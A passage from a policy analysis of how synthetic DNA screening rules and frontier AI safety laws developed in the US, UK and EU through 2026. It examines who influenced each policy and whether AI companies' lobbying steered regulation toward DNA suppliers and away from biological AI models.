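The order also set penalties for violations. Every federal life sciences grant must now include a term in which the recipient agrees that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The False Claims Act punishes knowingly false claims for government money, but the government normally has to show that the falsehood mattered to the payment. A recipient who has signed this term will find it hard to argue that a false claim of compliance didn't matter. Violators can also lose funding immediately and be barred from new grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation may count against the whole institution.

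The penalties in these terms cover all the research rules under the order, including those on screening, so they are weak evidence that anyone lobbied for tougher screening in particular.

### The AI Action Plan and the advice before it

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made three recommendations on biosecurity. Institutions with federal research funding should be required to use DNA suppliers that screen, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. OSTP should bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. CAISI should work with security agencies and research institutions to test AI models for national security risks.

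The government asked for public comments before writing the plan. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's submission is dated 20 March 2025, early enough to have influenced both the May order and the plan. But officials could have taken the funding condition from the existing framework, and part of the May order's wording came from Biden's text.

Others wrote in after the May order, when officials were working on the new framework:

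- EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from June, stressed regular updates to screening standards. The order already required a review at least every four years, so on this point EBRC was asking for more of what Trump had decided.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent advice in July. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) wanted the rule to apply to entire institutions and to all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis. NSTM-6 is tied to life sciences funding, which is probably most of what ARI wanted but not all of it.
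- ARI also asked Congress to put the requirement into law, so that it would not change with each administration. Congress has not done so.

None of these comments is good evidence of influence. NSTM-6 also seems to depart from the plan's idea of suppliers sharing data, since screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. That could help the authorities notice a customer who tries several suppliers, but it wouldn't necessarily warn the other suppliers.

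### Eighteen months of uncertainty

The first stage of the 2024 framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, nine days before Trump ordered its replacement. The replacement was due in early August 2025 and came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. In the meantime, close observers disagreed about whether the old framework still applied.

The May order doesn't settle whether the 2024 screening framework remained in force. It required officials to suspend some gain-of-function funding until a new policy was ready, but contained no similar instruction about screening. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, announced only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the order had rescinded it. If so, the voluntary 2023 HHS guidance might have come back into effect, although some researchers told them they believed the 2024 framework had already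 cancelled that guidance.

The framework also had a second stage, planned for 13 October 2026. Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande (2026) explain in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* that suppliers would then have had to check sequences of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) instead of 200, and look for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. Less than two weeks before that date, the lawyer Ram (2026) was still telling companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the stage was about to begin, and complained that the promised guidance had not appeared. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline.

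No official explanation for the delay is known. Mehta and Hopkins say that staff and budget cuts at HHS stalled important biosecurity work. The White House was also writing its gain-of-function policy, which came out about ten months late, so officials may have had too much to do. There is little sign that anyone opposed screening, though opposition would also explain the delay. The delay suggests that none of screening's many supporters had enough influence to make the White House hurry.

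### What NSTM-6 requires

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified, check who the customer is, and report flagged orders. The comparison below uses NTI for the new policy, and Epstein and colleagues and Cerles and colleagues for the old one.

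| Feature | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof of compliance | Supplier's own attestation | Certification, with a screener verified by NIST |
| Testing | Assigned to Homeland Security, which had not produced a method by January 2025 | NIST tests screeners and suppliers |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
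| Benchtop machines | Checks on the buyer | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Buyers without federal money | Not covered | Not covered |

The biggest change is in who judges compliance. NIST will write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Commenters had been asking the government for a common list since at least 2020. The 50-nucleotide figure follows the 2023 HHS guidance. IGSC members have promised since 2009 to keep records for eight years, so the new record-keeping rule changes little for them, but a competitor that kept records for only three years will have to keep them longer. This fits the view that specialists and suppliers shaped the content of the policy regardless of who was president.

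The rule on benchtop machines is harder to attribute to a lobby. The day after the policy came out, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, no one worked full-time on securing these machines. Several groups had recommended controls on them, but this part of the policy went further than the effort behind it would suggest.

NSTM-6 takes effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in *Science*, reports three specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary screening to verification was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but criticised its vague wording and 50-nucleotide cut-off. Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back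 or exchange old ones, but don't have to.

Its other large gap is privately funded research. According to Cerles and colleagues, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The May order had directed officials to write a strategy for screening in such research within 180 days, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to act. By June 2026 Epstein and colleagues had seen no strategy. Under NSTM-6, agencies should encourage suppliers to apply it to all orders, but it includes no way to compel them.

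### The July 2026 research policy

The gain-of-function half of the order led to the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research in July 2026, which replaced a 2024 oversight policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2024 policy had been due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, set out the new policy's principles in the Wall Street Journal. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him as saying that some research is too risky to pursue, that risks must be monitored across all biomedical research, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them.

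The policy affects AI work mainly when researchers plan to build a design. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies if researchers plan to create or modify an agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the plan came from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of software that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. A laboratory could therefore train a model on viral genomes without breaking the policy, but the policy could apply once the laboratory decided to build one of the model's designs.

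This is close to the position protein designers had argued since 2024, that the risk becomes real when someone makes the molecule. But an administration eager for AI-driven science might have chosen the same approach without their help. In November 2025 the White House had launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and limits on biological software would have fitted badly with that aim. No known evidence shows that the designers lobbied on this policy. Some biologists thought the rest of the policy was far too restrictive.

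### The bills in Congress

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesis machines in the US screen orders and verify customers. The Department of Commerce would draw up the list of sequences of concern, with special attention to those that could help create a pandemic pathogen. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers. The bill would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, aimed at streamlining them.

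Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the bill, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies says it would move the industry in the right direction. The open letter of June 2026 asked for mandatory screening in general. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI thinks both bills have strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. It wants the merged bill to cover every supplier, give Commerce a year to write the rules and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

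Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next one. Earlier bills also failed, including one from 2023 by John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican. Screening bills have had sponsors in both parties for years without getting a decisive vote. Mehta and Hopkins blame congressional dysfunction more than opposition, noting that Congress has been passing few bills of any kind.

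### Who kept screening alive?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has one of the better claims to have influenced which provisions survived. Its final report included recommendations on screening and came out on 8 April 2025, four weeks before Trump's order, so the timing was right. Its chair, Todd Young, is a Republican senator, which probably gave it better access to a Republican White House than most biosecurity specialists had. The commission has continued to work across party lines. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two bills that its members and their allies introduced in September 2026, though these are about protecting biotechnology and biological data, not screening.

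Other groups could also have influenced the order through the commission. Alexander Titus, a commission member, had signed the protein designers' pledge, and a biosecurity fellow from the philanthropically funded Horizon programme supported Young's commission work. But four weeks is a short time for the commission's report to change an executive order, unless officials had seen it earlier or already agreed with it.

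The order put the OSTP director in charge of the new framework, working with the national security adviser. No known account identifies which of their staff wrote the screening clause, so there is no equivalent of Politico's reporting on RAND. The change of administration removed one explanation, that screening depended on the people around Biden whom philanthropic money had helped to train or employ. If it had, it should have been as vulnerable as the reporting duties.

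Supporters of screening also adapted to the new administration. FAI, one of the think tanks behind the 2026 open letter, said the letter's signatories included a bipartisan group of national security experts. A January 2026 briefing (ARI, 2026) cites Trump's order and a White House memo on research budgets. After the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, Cotton warned on Fox News about a Chinese biological threat, an argument for screening that does not depend on concerns about AI or gain-of-function research.

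### Was screening just cheap and popular?

Screening may have survived without any group having to save it, because it cost little and almost nobody objected to it. Cerles and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Deloitte, put the cost at about $15 an order, which is small compared with most research budgets. The government doesn't pay this cost directly.

However, the low cost depends on the strand length at which screening starts. One supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 custom short strands a day. If each were a separate order that needed screening, the cost would be 90,000 × $15, or $1.35 million a day. The real figure would be lower because one order can contain many strands, but the estimate shows why suppliers care about the cut-off. The rule's cut-off of 50 nucleotides exempts much of the market for the short strands that laboratories use in routine tests.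 The eight specialists whom Cerles and colleagues consulted generally supported that cut-off, partly because it was practical. Screening was cheap enough to survive partly because specialists and companies had spent years working out an affordable version.

Cross-party appeal is a better explanation than low cost for which provisions survived. The reporting duty in Biden's order was cheap too, since it made a few rich companies hand over the results of tests they had already chosen to run, but Trump dropped it. Republicans could see it as the start of AI regulation, whereas they could support screening as a defence against terrorists, China or careless laboratories.

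Even so, popularity would explain a renewal of the 2024 framework more easily than the stricter policy that replaced it. Trump could have kept self-attestation, which required less of suppliers and NIST. The penalties came from the gain-of-function campaign, but someone must also have wanted the policy to require verified screeners and machines that block unauthorised jobs. Monrad and colleagues thank "champions inside and outside of government" for the policy but don't name them.

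## Whose views counted in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU also took up synthesis screening, and a new American president could not revoke their policies. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed making screening compulsory.

The UK and the EU make policy differently, so different groups might have influence in each. A British department can take advice from a small panel and issue guidance without a vote. An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of ministers from the member states, and the Commission publishes much of what outsiders send it.

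### The British guidance and its American source

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in 2024. The guidance recommends that suppliers verify who their customers are, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, and find out what the material is for if an order looks suspicious. It also recommends that they keep records for three years and report any concerns they can't resolve to the Metropolitan Police. Makers of benchtop synthesis machines should build screening into their products.

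This advice is voluntary, but some of it rests on criminal law that can apply to suppliers' customers. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps or uses certain pathogens and toxins, or some of their genetic material, must notify the Home Office. Breaking these rules can mean up to five years in prison. DSIT asks suppliers to demand proof of notification before they fill an order for this material.

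DSIT evidently took much of the wording of its 2024 guidance from the American guidance of 2023. HHS had addressed that guidance to all entities "involved in the provision, use, and transfer of synthetic nucleic acids", and DSIT used the same phrase about individuals and organisations. DSIT also sorted people into principal users, end users and third-party vendors, as ASPR's *HHS Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* does. It kept "best match", the method that critics had attacked in 2010.

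The people who shaped the American guidance therefore also shaped the British guidance, perhaps without ever speaking to a British official. But the British guidance ties the definition of a sequence of concern to the UK's own lists of controlled pathogens, and it adds the check on Home Office notification.

### A think tank with a seat on the panel

The best documented outside voice in the UK is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that Open Philanthropy has supported. Nelson and Rose's *Report launch* describes a workshop on screening that CLTR ran for DSIT in October 2023, a year before the guidance, with people from universities, companies and policy organisations. The workshop was about overcoming the difficulties of putting screening into practice, which suggests that the department was already interested in the idea.

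CLTR later used its access to make the economic case for screening, but the policy had not changed by February 2026. In January a member of the House of Lords had asked what the government thought of CLTR's cost-benefit analysis, published the month before. The minister, Patrick Vallance, replied in February that CLTR sat on the department's advisory panel for responsible innovation in engineering biology and had presented the analysis there in January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). He did not say whether he accepted the findings, only that the guidance was voluntary and that the department was monitoring how many people followed it.

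The department had other advisers. In October 2024, a minister told MPs that the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council brings the government together with business and academic leaders (Parallel Parliament, 2024). DSIT planned to consult the council on updates to the guidance. CLTR's role is easier to see partly because it publishes its work and a peer happened to ask about it.

The same few organisations appear repeatedly in the UK and the US. A CLTR witness told a UK Parliament committee that she had been a fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. DSIT commissioned RAND Europe, which had worked with CLTR on the cost-benefit estimate, to study how far British suppliers and users had adopted screening. American campaigners then used the estimate. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) expected broadly similar results in the US. American and British officials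 who find the economic case persuasive may therefore be relying on the same calculation.

### Is the UK about to make screening compulsory?

In August 2026, UK ministers were considering whether to require screening by law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that one option was to amend existing laws. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. Intervening could act as a restriction on models, since it might limit what developers can train on. No bill is known to have followed.

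Ministers took up the idea seven months after the presentation, so CLTR's analysis may have influenced them. But Bloomberg linked their interest to a broader series of warnings from scientists, technology companies and officials. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also just abolished DSIT, the department whose panel CLTR sat on. If the government still legislates, screening policy in Britain will have survived a change of officials, much as it did in the US.

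### Government scientists and the companies

The UK relies more on its own testers than on rules for developers. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to King's College London, it has a standing capacity to test whether they could assist chemical or biological misuse. In May 2024 the institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 of its private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Those models are long out of date, but the institute had its own questions, so ministers did not have to rely entirely on the companies' tests.

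The institute still needs the companies' cooperation to test a model before release, and it can't block the release. Its findings can inform policy, but few public records show what ministers did with the findings on biology.

In October 2026 the companies also became funders of British biosecurity. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' share consists of computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British developer of biological AI models, will contribute research and tools.

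The lab will work with government health and defence scientists on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. It won't write rules for its backers, but it does give two frontier companies a regular working relationship with the officials who advise on biological threats. The government may also find it awkward to impose costly duties on companies that provide up to two-thirds of the lab's launch support. The public sector still has some independent influence. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

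### The EU's proposed screening law

The EU's screening rules are a small part of the European Biotech Act, a draft law meant mainly to help European health biotechnology companies grow. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes mandatory screening, record-keeping and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern". Some accounts add that the rules would cover every seller, with audits and fines of up to 5% of annual revenue. These details are secondhand, and the European Parliament and ministers could still change the rules.

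The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies screening largely on commercial grounds. It argues that inconsistent or missing national rules on products such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens raise companies' costs, leave competitors on unequal terms and weaken prevention. Gammack makes a similar argument in the US, but the Commission may have reached it without a DNA supplier's influence. One of the proposal's legal bases is a treaty article on removing obstacles within the single market, so the Commission's lawyers had reason to describe screening as a market problem whatever their original concern.

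The EU's screening rules are in the Biotech Act regulation, which was still a proposal in October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) is about a companion directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, so headlines that June made the screening law sound closer than it was. According to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), all the parties in the Austrian debate welcomed the Act's aims, and one member passed on the Austrian states' complaint that too much power was going to the Commission. OTS's account doesn't mention screening, so legislators probably aren't arguing about it.

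### Who asked for the European rules?

The Commission received 222 responses to its call for evidence in May and June 2025. Companies and business associations sent 113 of them (51%), while academic institutions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sent 64 (29%). But in the Commission's summary, the complaint that voluntary screening led to inconsistent compliance came from the academics and NGOs, and the Commission then proposed the mandatory screening they wanted.

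That is preference attainment, but the evidence for influence is weaker. The responses covered the whole Act, and the summary doesn't include a count of those that mentioned DNA. "NGO" could mean a patients' group or a biosecurity think tank. A larger consultation drew 359 contributions but closed only five weeks before the proposal came out, leaving little time for it to change the draft.

Officials also had their own reasons to act. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff analysis, mentions a joint risk assessment with member states that found biosecurity risks in need of mitigation. It also cites a 2024 preparedness report in which Sauli Niinistö, the former Finnish president, warned about synthetic pathogens, and a July 2025 resolution in which the European Parliament recognised the need for screening standards. The staff published their analysis five months after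 the proposal, so it may make the decision look tidier than it was, but Niinistö's report and the Parliament's resolution both came before the proposal.

The Commission's summaries identify groups rather than organisations, so readers can't use them to trace a screening clause to a named proposer. The individual responses could show who asked for a clause first. The EU's transparency register records lobbyists' declared spending and links them to meetings with senior officials, so it could show who had access, but neither source would show who changed a drafter's mind.

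### The AI Act and the history of a phrase

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

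These duties mostly don't apply to biological AI models. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so Evo 2 used about 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is well above Biden's biological threshold but only about a fifth of the EU's. Evo 2 probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act either, because the Commission's guidelines generally apply that term to models that can generate language, images or video.

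The Act's wording on biological weapons also appears in two earlier documents. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", apparently with a comma missing after "design". The code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments issued in October 2023 contains the same phrase, also without the comma. The phrase appears with the comma in voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, which the White House had published three months before the G7 code. The shared omission makes it unlikely that the Act and the G7 code were worded independently.

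The wording therefore passed from an agreement between the White House and AI companies, through the G7, into European law. This is some of the best evidence that the companies' early agreements shaped how other governments describe biological risk, but it doesn't show whether a company or an official wrote the phrase. European legislators also attached the words to binding duties, although the companies preferred voluntary commitments.

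### Who wrote the Code of Practice?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Nine independent experts led the three working groups on safety:

- Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in biomedicine in Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks.
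- Yoshua Bengio, who had testified alongside Amodei in 2023, chaired the group on technical safeguards.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies.

Two of the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the UK's AI Safety Institute. Another, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded. None of the nine came from a biosecurity organisation, so AI specialists were in charge of how the code treats biological weapons.

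Biological risk was in the code from the first draft, in November 2024, so comparing the drafts doesn't show who put it there. It probably came from the recital. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but by the third, in March 2025, this had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final code of July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Critics such as Deborah Raji had feared this kind of outcome, in which catastrophic risks displace harms that already occur.

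Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code covers biological risk despite the companies' access, but OpenAI and Anthropic already tested for it and had little reason to object.

### The three compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Penalty | Best-documented voices | Quality of the evidence |
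|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life sciences money, and through them their suppliers | Loss of funding; a ban on new grants for up to five years | Biosecurity specialists and DNA suppliers | Good on content, poor on who got it adopted |
| UK: 2024 screening guidance | Nobody, though separate laws restrict dangerous material | None for ignoring the guidance | HHS, through its text; CLTR | Good on copying and on CLTR's access, poor on CLTR's influence |
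| UK: tests by the AI Security Institute | Nobody | None | Government scientists and frontier companies | Good that testing happens, poor on its effect on policy |
| EU: Biotech Act, if adopted | Sellers of products of concern | Fines, by secondhand accounts up to 5% of annual revenue | Academics and NGOs as groups; EU officials | Moderate, with no named proposer |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; the code itself is voluntary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The White House and seven companies, for the wording; the independent chairs | Good on wording, poor on who wanted the duty |

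The UK, the EU and the US all chose screening, although officials in each place listened to different people. If access to officials had decided policy, a think tank on a British panel, academics replying to the EU and DNA suppliers commenting to HHS would each have had to persuade officials separately to choose screening, which would be a strange coincidence.

They may not have had to, because the governments were in contact with one another. DSIT wrote that it was working internationally to promote screening and align approaches with its partners. The UK government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, lists memorandums with the US and Japan that cover aligning their efforts to counter biological threats. Mehta and Hopkins credit informal networks of officials with spreading screening, and the shared wording in the British guidance is stronger evidence for this than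 which countries acted. The UK's adoption of screening is therefore not independent evidence that governments choose it on its merits. The EU is harder to judge, but a close match between the Biotech Act's definitions and HHS's would suggest copying there too.

Trade gives governments another reason to adopt similar rules. Because of the American market-access requirements that Hopkins describes, a European supplier that wants American customers may have to screen anyway. It would then have reason to want its local rivals to bear the same cost, which could make a European mandate easier to pass. Trade can't explain why DSIT reused sentences from HHS.

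The duties on AI developers provide a more independent comparison because the governments did not converge on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had access to officials in Washington, London and Brussels, but only the EU imposes binding duties on them. Timing may explain this difference more than lobbying does. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so when EU legislators became worried about general-purpose models, they already had a bill to which they could add the duties, while Congress and the British Parliament did not.

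## Did unequal influence tilt policy toward synthesis screening?

The laws enacted by late 2026 complicate the suspicion that AI developers used their greater influence to push regulation onto DNA suppliers. California, New York and Illinois had imposed duties on the largest AI developers, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI models. No federal or state law was known to make private DNA suppliers screen their orders, and NSTM-6 applies only to suppliers that want customers with federal research money.

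The developers who did escape regulation are the ones who make biological AI models. The question is why American officials left those models unregulated while continuing to strengthen synthesis screening, and whether anyone's influence was responsible.

### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

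These duties don't set a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. California Assembly staff wrote that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

New York's legislature tried to go further. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with lighter duties that December. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and notes that the final text closely follows parts of California's law. Legislators later repealed the original article and replaced it with one they said was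 meant to "create more transparency", printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law, and its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

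Biological AI models mostly fall outside these laws because of two definitions. California, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly all define a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA would probably not qualify. To count as a frontier model, a foundation model must also have used more than 10^26 training operations. Evo 2 used roughly 2.2 × 10^24, about 2% of that.

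There may be exceptions. California counts the computing power used to train the original model as well as any later training, so a biology model that a company adapts from a very large chatbot could exceed the limit. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind might be covered for this reason, depending on how OpenAI built it and whether it still counts as a general-purpose model.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though those companies' models might need further legislation one day. They also wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice", and that the state needed to make reporting mandatory and consistent. The state started from what the leading companies were already doing, as HHS had done with DNA suppliers in 2010.

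### Proposals to restrict biological models and their data

A lack of proposals can't explain why officials left biological models alone. In August 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Anita Cicero, Tom Inglesby and colleagues published a proposal in *Science* for assessing some models before release. Later proposals have focused more on training data. A developer needs suitable data to make a model good at designing viruses, and much of the most worrying data may not exist yet.

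More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a 2025 workshop paper, developed the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Data at the lowest level would stay open. The more a dataset could help someone train a dangerous model, the higher its level would be and the stricter the controls on who could use it and how.

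Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues brought the proposal to *Science* in February 2026, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. They wanted to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open, and have governments regularly reassess the limits. Two sets of initials in the abstract match Inglesby and Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, and Crook is apparently the Oxford protein researcher who had already called for stronger guardrails. If these identifications are right, the proposal came from biosecurity specialists and at least one scientist who works on proteins.

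Other organisations have proposed something similar. NTI wants tiered access to data, with protections that match the risk, but says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) proposes managed access partly to help science, and complains that American biological data sits in separate collections that don't work well together.

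| Date | Proposal | Who made it | Known result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Government tests of biological tools for dangerous capabilities | Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose | Not adopted |
| August 2024 | Assessment before release for models trained on sensitive or extensive biological data | Bloomfield, Cicero, Inglesby and colleagues | Not adopted |
| 2025 | Government tests of the most capable biological models, including non-commercial ones | CSIS | No regular programme known |
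| February 2026 | Limits on access to a narrow set of pathogen data | Bloomfield and colleagues | Not adopted |
| May 2026 | Managed access to biological data more generally | Judd | Not adopted |

One objection is that data useful to an attacker may also be urgently needed in a pandemic. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia scholar who admired the *Science* proposal asked how it would have worked in early 2020. Vaccine designers started work within days of the virus's genome being published, so even a short delay over permissions could have been harmful. An emergency exemption would help, but someone would have to decide quickly, with little information, that there was an emergency.

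Nobody has yet shown how much the controls would improve safety, either. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that they could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the research to confirm this or building the policy infrastructure to implement them. BlueDot trains people to work on AI risks and wants someone to take on the problem, so it has some reason to stress how neglected it is. Still, an official who wanted to adopt data controls in 2026 would have had a promising design but no working system to copy.

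The closest bill in Congress to these proposals may be S. 3952, which the Congressional Research Service describes as partly meant to guard against unintended use of AI to develop biological and other threats. It would mainly have NIST set standards and support AI research. Another bill, S. 4363, would only have the next biodefence threat assessment consider the risks of engineering biology.

### The case for a tilt

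The argument that unequal influence tilted policy toward synthesis screening starts with its cost, which falls on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. Screening would have suited frontier companies and protein designers very well if they wanted governments to act on AI and biology without regulating AI.

The June 2026 open letter organised by two think tanks looks like evidence that unequal influence tilted policy toward synthesis screening. Its signatories said the rapid progress of AI made action urgent. They asked Congress to make DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines screen orders, verify customers and keep records. They asked for no requirements on AI developers, such as tests, safeguards, limits on training data or controls on releasing biological models. The table shows how a mandate would probably affect some of the signatories FAI lists.

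| Signatories | Examples | Likely effect of a screening mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Alexandr Wang of Meta | Almost no new cost |
| Gene synthesis executives | Emily Leproust of Twist, Jason Gammack of Ansa, Sridhar Govindarajan of ATUM | Compliance costs, but fewer rivals that skip screening |
| Founders of screening companies | Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid, Gary Abel of Fourth Eon | More customers |
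| Protein designers | David Baker | Checks on the DNA they order, none on their models |
| Biosecurity specialists | Tom Inglesby, Kevin Esvelt, David Relman | A policy that many of them had long supported |
| People who work on open AI models | Nathan Lambert, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI | No limits on releasing models |
| Critics of AI companies or their claims | Sayash Kapoor, Tristan Harris | No obvious personal stake |

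Yann LeCun openly proposed controls on DNA as an alternative to controls on AI, and Baker and Church did so more cautiously.

The technology industry has also fought laws on models. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* describes major lobbying campaigns around SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That August, Jason Kwon, the OpenAI chief strategy officer who would sign the screening letter in 2026, wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose it, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. New York's legislators later had to give up some of the duties they had passed.

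The letter itself is weaker evidence of AI companies' influence than it seems. Its organisers wanted people who disagree about AI to sign it, and it states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". People who release open models would have been much less likely to sign if the letter had called for limits on releasing them. Kapoor, who is sceptical of many claims about AI, might not have signed a text that treated chatbots as proven weapons advisers. The organisers could therefore have left out limits on models to attract more signatories, rather than because AI companies insisted on it.

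Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for duties on themselves, but their proposals target the most capable general-purpose models and would do little about the tools that protein designers use.

### The case that screening was simply the better choice

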